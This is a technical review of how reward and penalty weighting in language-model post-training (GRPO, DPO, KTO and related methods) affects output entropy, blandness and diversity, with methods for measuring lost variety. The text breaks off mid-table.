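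The difference comes largely from the small number of answers in each group. If a group contains the second answer but not the third, rewarding the second lowers the probability of the third, even though both are right. Penalizing the first raises the probability of both. Rewards therefore amplify chance differences in sampling, much as in the earlier experiment, where a model that earned equal rewards for 1 and 2 ended up producing only one of them. Other details, such as making several updates on each batch, may also contribute.

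Penalties still don't affect all right answers equally. After the penalty on the first answer, the second is 3.7 times as likely as the third, up from 3 times. Entropy has risen, but variety among the right answers has fallen slightly. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They argue that reinforcement learning reduces diversity among right answers, while penalties fall hardest on the most common errors and so flatten the distribution of wrong answers. High overall entropy can therefore come from variety among wrong answers.

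### A test on open-ended questions

Most follow-ups use mathematics or code, but in *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions from the RJUA and CMD datasets, where answers can't simply be checked as right or wrong. The reward combined correct formatting, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and an LLM judge's score for the reasoning. Answers that scored at or above their group's average counted as positive and the rest as negative.

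One series of training runs fixed the positive weight at 1 and varied the negative weight from 0.05 to 5, and a second series did the reverse. Heavier negative weights kept entropy higher and made answers longer. With a negative weight of 5, the model reached the highest training reward of the first series but fluctuated a lot late in training. Heavier positive weights lowered entropy and shortened answers, and at a positive weight of 5 entropy collapsed almost completely.

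Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative answers should have about five times the weight of positive ones. That ratio gave the best results on word overlap and similarity in meaning on RJUA, but not on CMD, where a positive weight of 0.2 and a negative weight of 1 gave a similarity of 0.754, lower than the 0.787 for equal weights and the 0.808 for a ratio of one to ten. Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise, since two reported results for ordinary GRPO on RJUA differ by 0.011 on word overlap.

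Which half of the update looks better also depends on how one measures quality.

| Training, tested on CMD | Word overlap | Similarity in meaning | LLM judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive answers only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Negative answers only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Both, with GRPO | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

The judge, which assessed accuracy, completeness, safety, reasoning and clarity, rated the model trained on positive answers well above the one trained on negative answers. On RJUA the gap was smaller, and ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher than either. The first two columns, which Zeng and colleagues treat as signs of diversity, measure closeness to one reference answer, so a model could score well on both by giving the same answer every time. The entropy results are better evidence that heavier negative weights preserve variety, but they don't show whether the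 more varied answers were good.

To avoid choosing a fixed ratio, Zeng and colleagues multiply the positive weight by the current entropy divided by the starting entropy, so rewards count for less as the policy narrows and more as it becomes more random. This kept entropy steady, whereas entropy grew out of control with a fixed ratio of one to five. But the fixed ratio's reported scores on RJUA, 0.337 for overlap and 0.983 for similarity, were slightly higher than the adaptive method's 0.330 and 0.973.

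### When failures get too much weight

Heavy penalties can cause a collapse even when entropy stays high. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the relative weight of successes and failures. Weighting successes more heavily made entropy collapse, as in the earlier studies. Weighting failures more heavily kept entropy high and brought fast early progress, but later the reward declined, pass@100 fell and ordinary GRPO caught up.

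The researchers looked for the cause in the changes training made to the model's weights, which can combine many independent adjustments. In the failure-weighted runs, a single adjustment accounted for 78–96% of the change in the output layer, which produces the logits, compared with about 61% in balanced runs. In the 7B model, failure-weighted training also concentrated up to 90% of its overall weight change in that layer, compared with less than 10% in balanced training.

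The proposed explanation is that correct programs resemble one another, while failed ones go wrong in many different ways. When training adds up penalties on many unrelated failures, their specific effects cancel out and only the shared effect remains, which here was a general push against words that don't belong in code. The model quickly learns to avoid those words and then has trouble learning anything else.

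Entropy did not correlate with pass@100 across the methods compared, so a designer who watches only entropy could miss this kind of collapse. Decugis and colleagues recommend balanced weights early in training and extra weight on failures only late, when the aim is to exploit what the model has learned. Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite order, with penalties alone as a possible warm-up. The decline Zhu and colleagues saw in long runs fits Decugis and colleagues' explanation, but neither team compared the two schedules directly.

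Strong penalties can also shorten answers. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* that when a policy is already confident about a prompt, strong penalties may cause length collapse, a drastic shortening of answers. In the medical experiments, by contrast, penalties made answers longer. The tasks or the policy's initial confidence may explain the difference.

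Cheng and colleagues also show why one weight may not suit a mixture of tasks. At the start of training, their model got 48% of physics answers right, so rewards and penalties were about equally strong. On instruction-following prompts, it got 16% right, which produced a few very large positive advantages and many small negative ones. Their method weakens rewards where the model is confident and penalties where it is uncertain.

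### Weighting by difficulty

*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces AsymGRPO, which makes the weights depend on how hard each prompt is. If a fraction p of a group's answers are right, AsymGRPO gives each right answer the advantage ((1 − p)/p)^a and each wrong one −(p/(1 − p))^b. Ordinary GRPO is the special case where a and b are both 0.5. (Decugis and colleagues use the name AsymGRPO for a different method.) The table compares GRPO with the best setting Gu and colleagues found, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

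| Right answers in a group of eight | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | AsymGRPO, right | AsymGRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +5.76 | −0.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.17 | −2.18 |

The main change is a much larger reward for a rare success. The three-answer example suggests that this should spread probability. On Qwen3-4B, AsymGRPO averaged 59.4% across five mathematics benchmarks, against 56.5% for GRPO and 58.8% for the strongest rival. The result is sensitive to the settings, since raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the average to 56.6%.

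Gu and colleagues also changed one half of the update at a time, starting from a method that gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. Scaling only the rewards by difficulty raised both entropy and accuracy. Scaling only the penalties lowered entropy but still raised accuracy, from 53.7% to 54.5%. They call the entropy that the first change added productive and the entropy that the second removed noisy. Adding a general entropy bonus didn't help the model solve more of the problems it had previously failed every time.

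In explaining the second result, they warn against uniform penalties. A wrong solution often shares a long, correct opening with a right one, so penalizing every word of the wrong solution also makes the right one less likely. Difficulty scaling reduces this problem on hard prompts, where most attempts fail. They measured average accuracy, not pass@k at high k, so their results don't show whether the models kept a wider range of solutions.

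Luo and colleagues adjust the weights of individual words instead. They give more weight to rare words in rewarded answers, and one version also reduces the penalty on rare words in failed ones. This kept entropy near a chosen target for thousands of training steps and improved average accuracy on two AIME competitions by 4–8% over competing methods.

### Penalizing answers the model would not write

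In the methods so far, the policy writes the answers it is penalized for, so very improbable answers rarely come up in training. DPO often uses a fixed set of preference pairs written by people or other models, so the rejected answer may be one the policy would almost never produce. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that penalizing such answers causes the "squeezing effect".

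Suppose four answers have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, and an update with a step size of 1 penalizes the last one. The new probabilities are 95.7%, 3.2%, 0.9% and 0.2%. The most likely answer gains probability, while the second and third lose more than half of theirs even though the update didn't penalize them. Ren and Sutherland prove for simple softmax models that a penalty always lowers the probability of the rejected option and raises that of the most likely other option. The effect on the remaining options tends to be worse when the policy is already concentrated and when the rejected option is rare.

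This helps explain why, as preference training with DPO continues, the probability of the chosen answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. The probability moves to outputs that were already most likely, which may resemble neither answer and can include repeated phrases. The trend is worse after longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

This drop in the chosen answer's probability can occur because real answers diverge after a few words. From then on, the reward and the penalty act in different contexts, so their side effects on other outputs need not cancel. If a single softmax covered both the chosen and the rejected answer, equal and opposite updates would cancel those side effects, and the chosen answer's probability would rise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* also calls the effect likelihood displacement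 and traces it to the part of the update that penalizes the rejected answer.

Sampling fresh answers from the policy reduces the problem, because the rejected answers are then ones the policy might generate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO does this at every iteration. A designer who has to use a fixed dataset can check before training how probable the rejected answers are under the policy, and treat very improbable ones with caution.

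### Loss aversion in KTO

One preference method has explicit weights for good and bad examples. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. In its experiments, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer and maximizes

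- λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer
- λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one

Here r is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's, and z is a reference point that rises as the policy moves away from the reference model. The S-shaped function σ flattens at both ends, so a penalty fades once the answer is much less likely. The method is loss-averse if λ_U is larger than λ_D.

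Despite its name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is not loss-averse by default, since its weights for good examples (λ_D) and bad examples (λ_U) are both 1. When the data contain unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total influence of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_D should be between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1. They make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst outputs matters more.

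The following results come from a 7B model trained with λ_U fixed at 1. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH tests difficult reasoning.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The first row, where bad examples count double, is close to human loss aversion and has by far the lowest BBH score. Counting good examples double also hurt performance, so the table supports rough balance more than favouring gains. These benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are right, and they don't measure variety.

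### From mathematics to writing

The case for heavier penalties rests mainly on problems with right or wrong answers. A failed mathematics answer is wrong, so a penalty rarely falls on good work. In writing, a failure is usually an answer that scored below its group's average, so as the policy improves, heavier penalties increasingly fall on good prose.

Giving failures extra weight leaves the average direction of each prompt's update unchanged when scores are only right or wrong, but can change it when scores are graded. With graded scores, multiplying negative advantages by five has the same effect as changing the scores so that each point below the group's average counts five times as much as a point above it.

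In the earlier example of a plain and a bold style, counting shortfalls twice put the plain style ahead, and counting them five times favours it even more. The model could still word its plain answers in many ways, so heavier penalties might keep entropy high while making the writing blander.

The medical study is the closest test of this possibility, and its results are consistent with it. Training on negative answers kept entropy up, while the judge's score for the answers fell. This evidence is weak because medical answers have reference solutions and leave little room for boldness.

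The effect of penalties also depends on the starting model, because they move probability to other outputs that were already likely. Qwen models are good at math, so their next most likely solution is often right. But if a chat model is penalized for a clichéd story opening, its next most likely opening may be another cliché. In that case, the model would also need rewards for good openings to find anything better.

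The value of pass@k is also harder to carry over to writing. It depends on being able to pick the right attempt out of 256, which a program can do for mathematics but few readers would do for an essay. Pass@k doesn't measure variety either, since a model that solves every problem in only one way gets a perfect score. Variety is more valuable in writing, though, because a writing prompt has more good answers than most mathematics problems. In the experiments by Gai and colleagues, a bonus for unlikely answers helped on a number puzzle with many solutions and hurt on a mathematics benchmark with few.

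For a writing model, weighting failures and successes equally is the safer starting point. Before making penalties heavier, a designer can sample some answers and compare how probable the penalized and rewarded ones were per word under the policy. If the penalized answers are mostly common ones, heavier penalties should make the policy's output more varied. If they are mostly unusual ones, heavier penalties will make it less varied, and the designer should first check whether the judge is flagging flaws that aren't there.

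## Measuring blandness and lost diversity

Experts can detect blandness by rating answers one at a time, but detecting lost diversity requires comparing several answers, usually to the same prompt. To learn how a reward has affected a model, a designer should take both measurements before and after training, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

### Why an average score misses both problems

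Suppose experts score 100 answers before training and another 100 after it, giving 1 to a poor answer, 2 to an ordinary one and 3 to an excellent one.

| | Poor | Ordinary | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| After training | 2 | 92 | 6 | 2.04 |

The average has risen slightly, although the model now writes less than a third as many excellent answers.

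A model can lose diversity without lowering its average score, because every copy of a good story gets the same good mark. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Most benchmarks would also miss this drop. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% judged a model on a single answer or its best one.

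### Counting the kinds of answer

To measure diversity, a designer can sample 20 answers to one prompt and group those that share a main idea. Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse. Fourteen of the stories are about a lonely keeper who rescues a stranger, three are about a ghost, two are about a lamp that fails in a storm, and one is about a property developer. That makes four kinds of story, but a user would get the rescue 70% of the time, so the number of kinds overstates the variety.

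The effective number of kinds takes the group sizes into account. It is the number of equally common kinds that would give two random answers the same chance of matching:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one kind's share of the answers. Here the sum is 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.525, and the effective number is about 1.9. The model offers roughly as much choice as a coin toss between two plots.

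This measure is the inverse Simpson index. Some researchers use e^entropy instead, which gives rare kinds more influence and comes to 2.5 for the same stories, so results from the two formulas aren't comparable. The estimate also depends on the number of samples, since 20 samples can't contain more than 20 kinds, however many the model could produce. Squaring the shares also counts each answer as a match for itself. If we count only pairs of separate answers, 95 of the 190 pairs match and the estimate becomes 2.0. This correction is small here but much larger for a varied model.

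How the designer groups the answers usually matters more than the formula. Zhang and colleagues put two answers in the same group unless a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names belong to one group. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. Its labels matched the human ones on 79% of the remaining 100, so an automatic count will contain some mistakes.

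Answers that offer several options can distort the count. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and labelled what each answer compared time to. The effective number of kinds, calculated from entropy, was 6.2. But 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9, because 85% compared time to a river. Reporting the share of the most common kind next to the effective number makes this distortion easier to spot.

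### Wording, ideas and prompts

Grouping answers by meaning takes effort, so many studies use automatic measures. Lexical measures count distinct words and phrases. Embedding measures convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculate how similar the lists are. Both can count changes in wording as diversity even when the ideas are much the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues provide an example. They told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one embedding measure of variety more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. (That count is uncertain, because around two in five of the new metaphors didn't fit any clear idea.)

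Variety among responses to one prompt also differs from variety across prompts. One model might write the same poem every time it is given a particular subject, but a very different poem for each subject. Another might write 20 different poems about the sea and 20 about bread, but end all of them on a note of quiet hope. A user who asks for one poem on each of many subjects would find the second model more repetitive, even though it could score better on a test that resamples a single prompt.

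*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the diversity of outputs from 7-billion-parameter models trained with RLHF and with supervised fine-tuning. The models summarized Reddit posts and followed instructions. The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, meaning and logic. They compared the 16 outputs for one input to measure variety within an input, and the first output for every input to measure variety across inputs.

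RLHF substantially reduced variety among responses to the same prompt. It reduced variety across different prompts on only some of the measures, and it made the models better at handling unfamiliar inputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the loss appeared in summarization, but that there was no meaningful difference for instruction following. A summary has to stick to its source, so some of the lost variety may not have been worth keeping.

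Later results are equally mixed. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes a study that compared instruction-tuned models with their base models, the pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Across prompts, the tuned models had more varied wording but a narrower range of meaning. With a lexical measure alone, tuning would have appeared to make the models more diverse.

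### Measuring blandness

The most direct measure of blandness is the share of answers that experts place in the top tier. The experts should see the old and new models' answers in mixed order, without knowing which is which, and judge them against the same examples of excellent work. Having them pick the best tenth of each model's answers wouldn't work, because the share would always be a tenth. With 100 answers from each model, a fall from 20% to 10% is about the smallest that can be distinguished from sampling error.

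More than one expert should judge each answer, because people disagree about merits. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and the ratings often varied widely. A designer can report two counts: the answers that most experts put in the top tier, and the answers that at least one expert put there. The second count includes answers that one reader loves and the rest find odd, which a flaw-weighted reward may remove first.

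Measuring how typical the answers are under the base model takes less work. The designer averages the log-probability that the base model assigns to each word. An average of −2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14% per word, and −1.5 to about 22%. If the average rises during training, the policy's answers are becoming more typical of the base model.

Typicality is only a warning sign, though. Garbled text and misspellings are improbable too, so average typicality can rise just because the model makes fewer mistakes. Comparing only answers without serious flaws reduces this problem, but good plain prose can also be highly predictable.

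*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closest to measuring blandness with human readers. It compares the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 with two chat models built from it. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four subjects, including coffee and sleep, and people compared the poems in pairs.

| Model | Contests won for originality | For pleasantness | For overall preference |
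|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A reward model trained on such preferences would get little training signal to favour original poems, even if it never penalized a flaw. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary preference training can reward bland work, but they don't show that heavier penalties for flaws are the cause.

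Originality isn't the same as quality, either. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, so it wrote many poems that people disliked alongside its successes. The contests also had only five poems per model on each subject, which is too few to estimate how often either kind of model writes something excellent.

### Evidence that models repeat themselves

NoveltyBench is the broadest test that counts the different kinds of answer a model gives to a prompt. It contains 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital, and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models.

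The benchmark also gives a utility score from 0 to 10, based on an imaginary user who asks for another answer 80% of the time. Each new kind of answer adds its quality score, weighted less the later it appears, and repeats add nothing. The results below cover five of the models.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
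| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above 2.2, which is what a model would get by giving the same perfect answer ten times. Larger models in a family often repeated themselves more than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but many of them were poor, so counting distinct answers isn't enough.

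Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than those of most leading models. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have differed even more. But the test compares eight people with one model, and one person asked for a joke eight times might also repeat a favourite. The right comparison depends on whether the model is standing in for one writer or many.

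Jiang and colleagues used embeddings to compare a larger set of answers, sampling 50 from each model for each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

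Random pairs of answers scored much lower than those figures, at 0.1 to 0.2, but they usually answer different questions and so share neither a subject nor a format. The revised paper acknowledges that they are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8.

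Some of the sameness remains under this stricter comparison. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. It's still unclear whether the models are more alike than people would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and people might do so just as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

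### How preference training can add variety

Suppose a designer samples 20 answers to the same prompt from a model before preference training and another 20 after. Before training, all 20 differ but only five are good. After training, 19 are good, and these fall into eight kinds, with 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 answers. The one bad answer is unlike the rest.

| What the designer counts | Before | After |
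|---|---|---|
| Kinds among all 20 answers | 20 | 9 |
| Kinds among the good answers | 5 | 8 |
| Kinds in a random five good answers, on average | 5 | 3.8 |

Training appears to reduce variety in the first row and increase it in the second. Both readings are correct. Training removed many varied bad answers and gave the user more good options, but it also made each good answer less likely to add something new.

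Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found this pattern in real models. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying only the input to a function, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. For stories written from 100 prompts, an LLM judge scored quality and similarity.

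The table compares preference-trained models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The figures are effect sizes, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the preference-trained models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
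| Variety of content, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference-trained models also did better than base models on the measure in the last row. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the models with supervised fine-tuning. They did better overall because many more of their programs were valid.

This is strong evidence against the simple claim that preference training leaves users with less choice. It says less about excellence, because a program only has to run to count as valid. The story results depend heavily on quality as well. For each pair of stories, the formula multiplies the two quality scores by the difference in content:

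score = quality A × quality B × (1 − similarity)

Suppose stories of quality 0.4 have a similarity of 0.2, and training raises quality to 0.8 and similarity to 0.6. The difference in content halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, but the score doubles, from 0.13 to 0.26. A higher score therefore means the set of stories is more useful, but not necessarily more varied.

A designer who borrows the pairwise formula for programs should also change how it treats broken code. As printed, the formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would therefore score about 0.5, while a model that always writes the working program would score 0.

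*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates quality from variety in tasks with checkable answers by measuring the diversity among correct answers and the extra diversity that wrong answers add. If only the second measure falls during training, the model has merely stopped making so many different mistakes.

Trained models don't always score higher on diversity when only valid answers are counted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares researchers' definitions of diversity, cites work by Sorensen and colleagues on tasks with many valid answers, where trained models covered fewer of them than base models did. The two findings are compatible if base models failed less often on those tasks than at writing a program that runs, since training would then have had fewer failures to remove.

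Even the form of the request can reverse a result. West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7, and most deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much as the base model, or more. When asked for ten numbers in one reply, three of the four fine-tuned 70B models gave a more even spread than the base model, because they avoided repeats, which a truly random list of ten usually contains. A user who asks for ten story ideas may therefore get a varied list even if the model gives every user the same one.

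### Models with too much variety

A low effective number is a problem only if the answers ought to vary more than they do. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare a model with a target, such as the answers of real people, using a collision ratio:

ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two target answers match

A ratio above 1 means the model is more repetitive than the target, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, or over-dispersed. If people's lighthouse stories had an effective number of 4, the model with 1.9 would have a ratio of 2.1.

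Of four small open chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families, three were too repetitive on questions from three large social surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where answers were compared by structural similarity instead of exact match, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote programs that resembled one another less than people's programs did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

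This result is evidence against the idea that language models are always too uniform, but more variety in code isn't necessarily better. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while some of the models' programs may have differed because they were wrong. The ratio also depends on how similarity is measured, so a model's programs could be over-dispersed in structure and still all use the same algorithm.

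### A narrow default and a lost ability

All the tests so far sample only what a model does by default. A model that usually writes sad endings may still be able to write a funny one on request, in which case the loss of diversity matters much less. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures default behavior and ability separately.

They used everyday dilemmas in which each of two actions expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs per model. They then asked new questions, once neutrally and once with an instruction to answer from a stated side. They did this with versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

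The models' defaults moved almost entirely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Their ability to argue the other side declined more slowly, but enough training reduced it too, even on subjects absent from the training data. More training steps and a weaker KL penalty both made this decline worse. The ability lasted longer when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing between two.

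In most of the failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had almost completely lost this ability and briefly trained them to recognize both sides. Recognition and instruction-following both rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

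Training on only one side of every question is much more extreme than ordinary preference training, so these runs don't show how much ability deployed models have lost. But they suggest an extra test for a writing model. Besides sampling stories from a neutral prompt, a designer can ask for a story with a particular style or viewpoint and have readers check whether the result matches the request. If the model can still write the rarer kinds on request, its narrow default may be acceptable. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

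### When less variety is better

When a question has one right answer, a model whose answers differ in content must be getting some of them wrong. Suppose a model gives the right drug dose 90% of the time and never gives the same wrong dose twice. Its effective number of answers is about 1.2. Training that lowers this number to 1.0 improves the model only if the remaining answer is the right one, so the designer has to report accuracy as well.

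The variety found in human answers isn't always the right target for a model. A model that simulates survey respondents should vary its answers about as much as people do, but a model that answers medical questions shouldn't reproduce the range of things people believe. It is better to sort the test prompts into those with one right answer, those with several, and those that are fully open, and to set a separate target for each group. An average over all the prompts could stay the same while factual answers become less reliable and stories become more alike.

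Responses to many prompts should agree in some ways and vary in others. Twenty essays on why bread goes stale should all attribute it to the change in the starch, so the effective number of explanations should be 1. The openings, examples and comparisons can differ, and a designer can regroup the essays by each of these. If 18 of them open with a loaf going hard in a sealed bag, the policy has converged on one good opening.

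## Finding the cause of lost diversity and choosing a remedy

If a model's stories become more alike after training with a flaw-weighted reward, the cause may be the judge, the fine-tuning data, the raters' tastes, the training objective or the choice of preference pairs. Each needs a different remedy. If the fine-tuning data is at fault, softening the judge's penalties will add flaws to the stories but little variety.

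### Fine-tuning data

The quickest check is to compare the variety of samples from the base model and from the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. If most of the variety was lost before the judge scored any answers, the judge didn't cause that loss.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applies this check to Olmo 3, a family of open models with a version released from every training stage. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped both fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety in meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over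 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both Think and Instruct. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model but showed a smaller loss, so the broader data restored some variety, typically about 40% of what Think had lost. This is good evidence that the data matters, though the two sets of examples differ in more than the number of models that wrote them.

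RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less capable. It solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Its stories were as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons with them. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the variety in their stories but won over 97% of their comparisons with the base model.

Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming benchmark and 38% on another. In mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on tasks with strict format instructions, 83% did. A designer should therefore repeat the stage-by-stage check on correct answers alone.

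If fine-tuning is the cause, the remedy is to collect example answers from more models and in more styles. The paper advises against using only one or two source models when variety matters. It warns that broader data may only delay the loss of diversity, since Think and Instruct ended at almost the same level.

The researchers also tested whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasons before answering. When they made it answer immediately, accuracy fell by 8–32% depending on the task, and variety hardly changed. They conclude that changing how people use the model can't fix the loss on its own. That goes further than their test, which covered only one such change. Another, asking for several answers at once, works much better.

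### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute lost diversity to typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. A reward model trained on their choices then learns

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution for KL-penalized training gives a simple result for answers of equal quality:

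final probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three jokes are equally good, no judge penalizes any of them, and their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6. The sixth powers of the probabilities are about 0.047, 0.0007 and 0.000001, so the first joke ends up with about 98% of the probability and the third with almost none.

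To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These estimates show that raters favoured predictable answers, but some of that preference may be justified. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing is often more predictable.

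The estimates also use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the first joke's share rises from 60% to only 61%. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself.

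A stage-by-stage comparison in the same paper points to other causes as well. On a poetry task, the base model behind the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 20.8%, and DPO reduced it further to 10.8%. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference comparisons, so biased comparisons can't explain the first drop.

To test for typicality bias, a designer can collect pairs of answers of similar length that experts consider equally good, then score them with the reward model or judge. If the answer that is more probable under the reference model wins much more than half the time, the scores are biased toward typical text.

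### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer. A model asked for a single joke will most likely give the same joke it usually gives, but a model asked for five jokes with probabilities will most likely give a set of different ones.

They compared this request with a plain request for one answer and a plain request for five. The automatic scores below measure variety in meaning from 0 to 100, averaged over several models. Readers rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

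| Request | Poems, automatic | Stories, automatic | Jokes, automatic | Poems, readers | Stories, readers | Jokes, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
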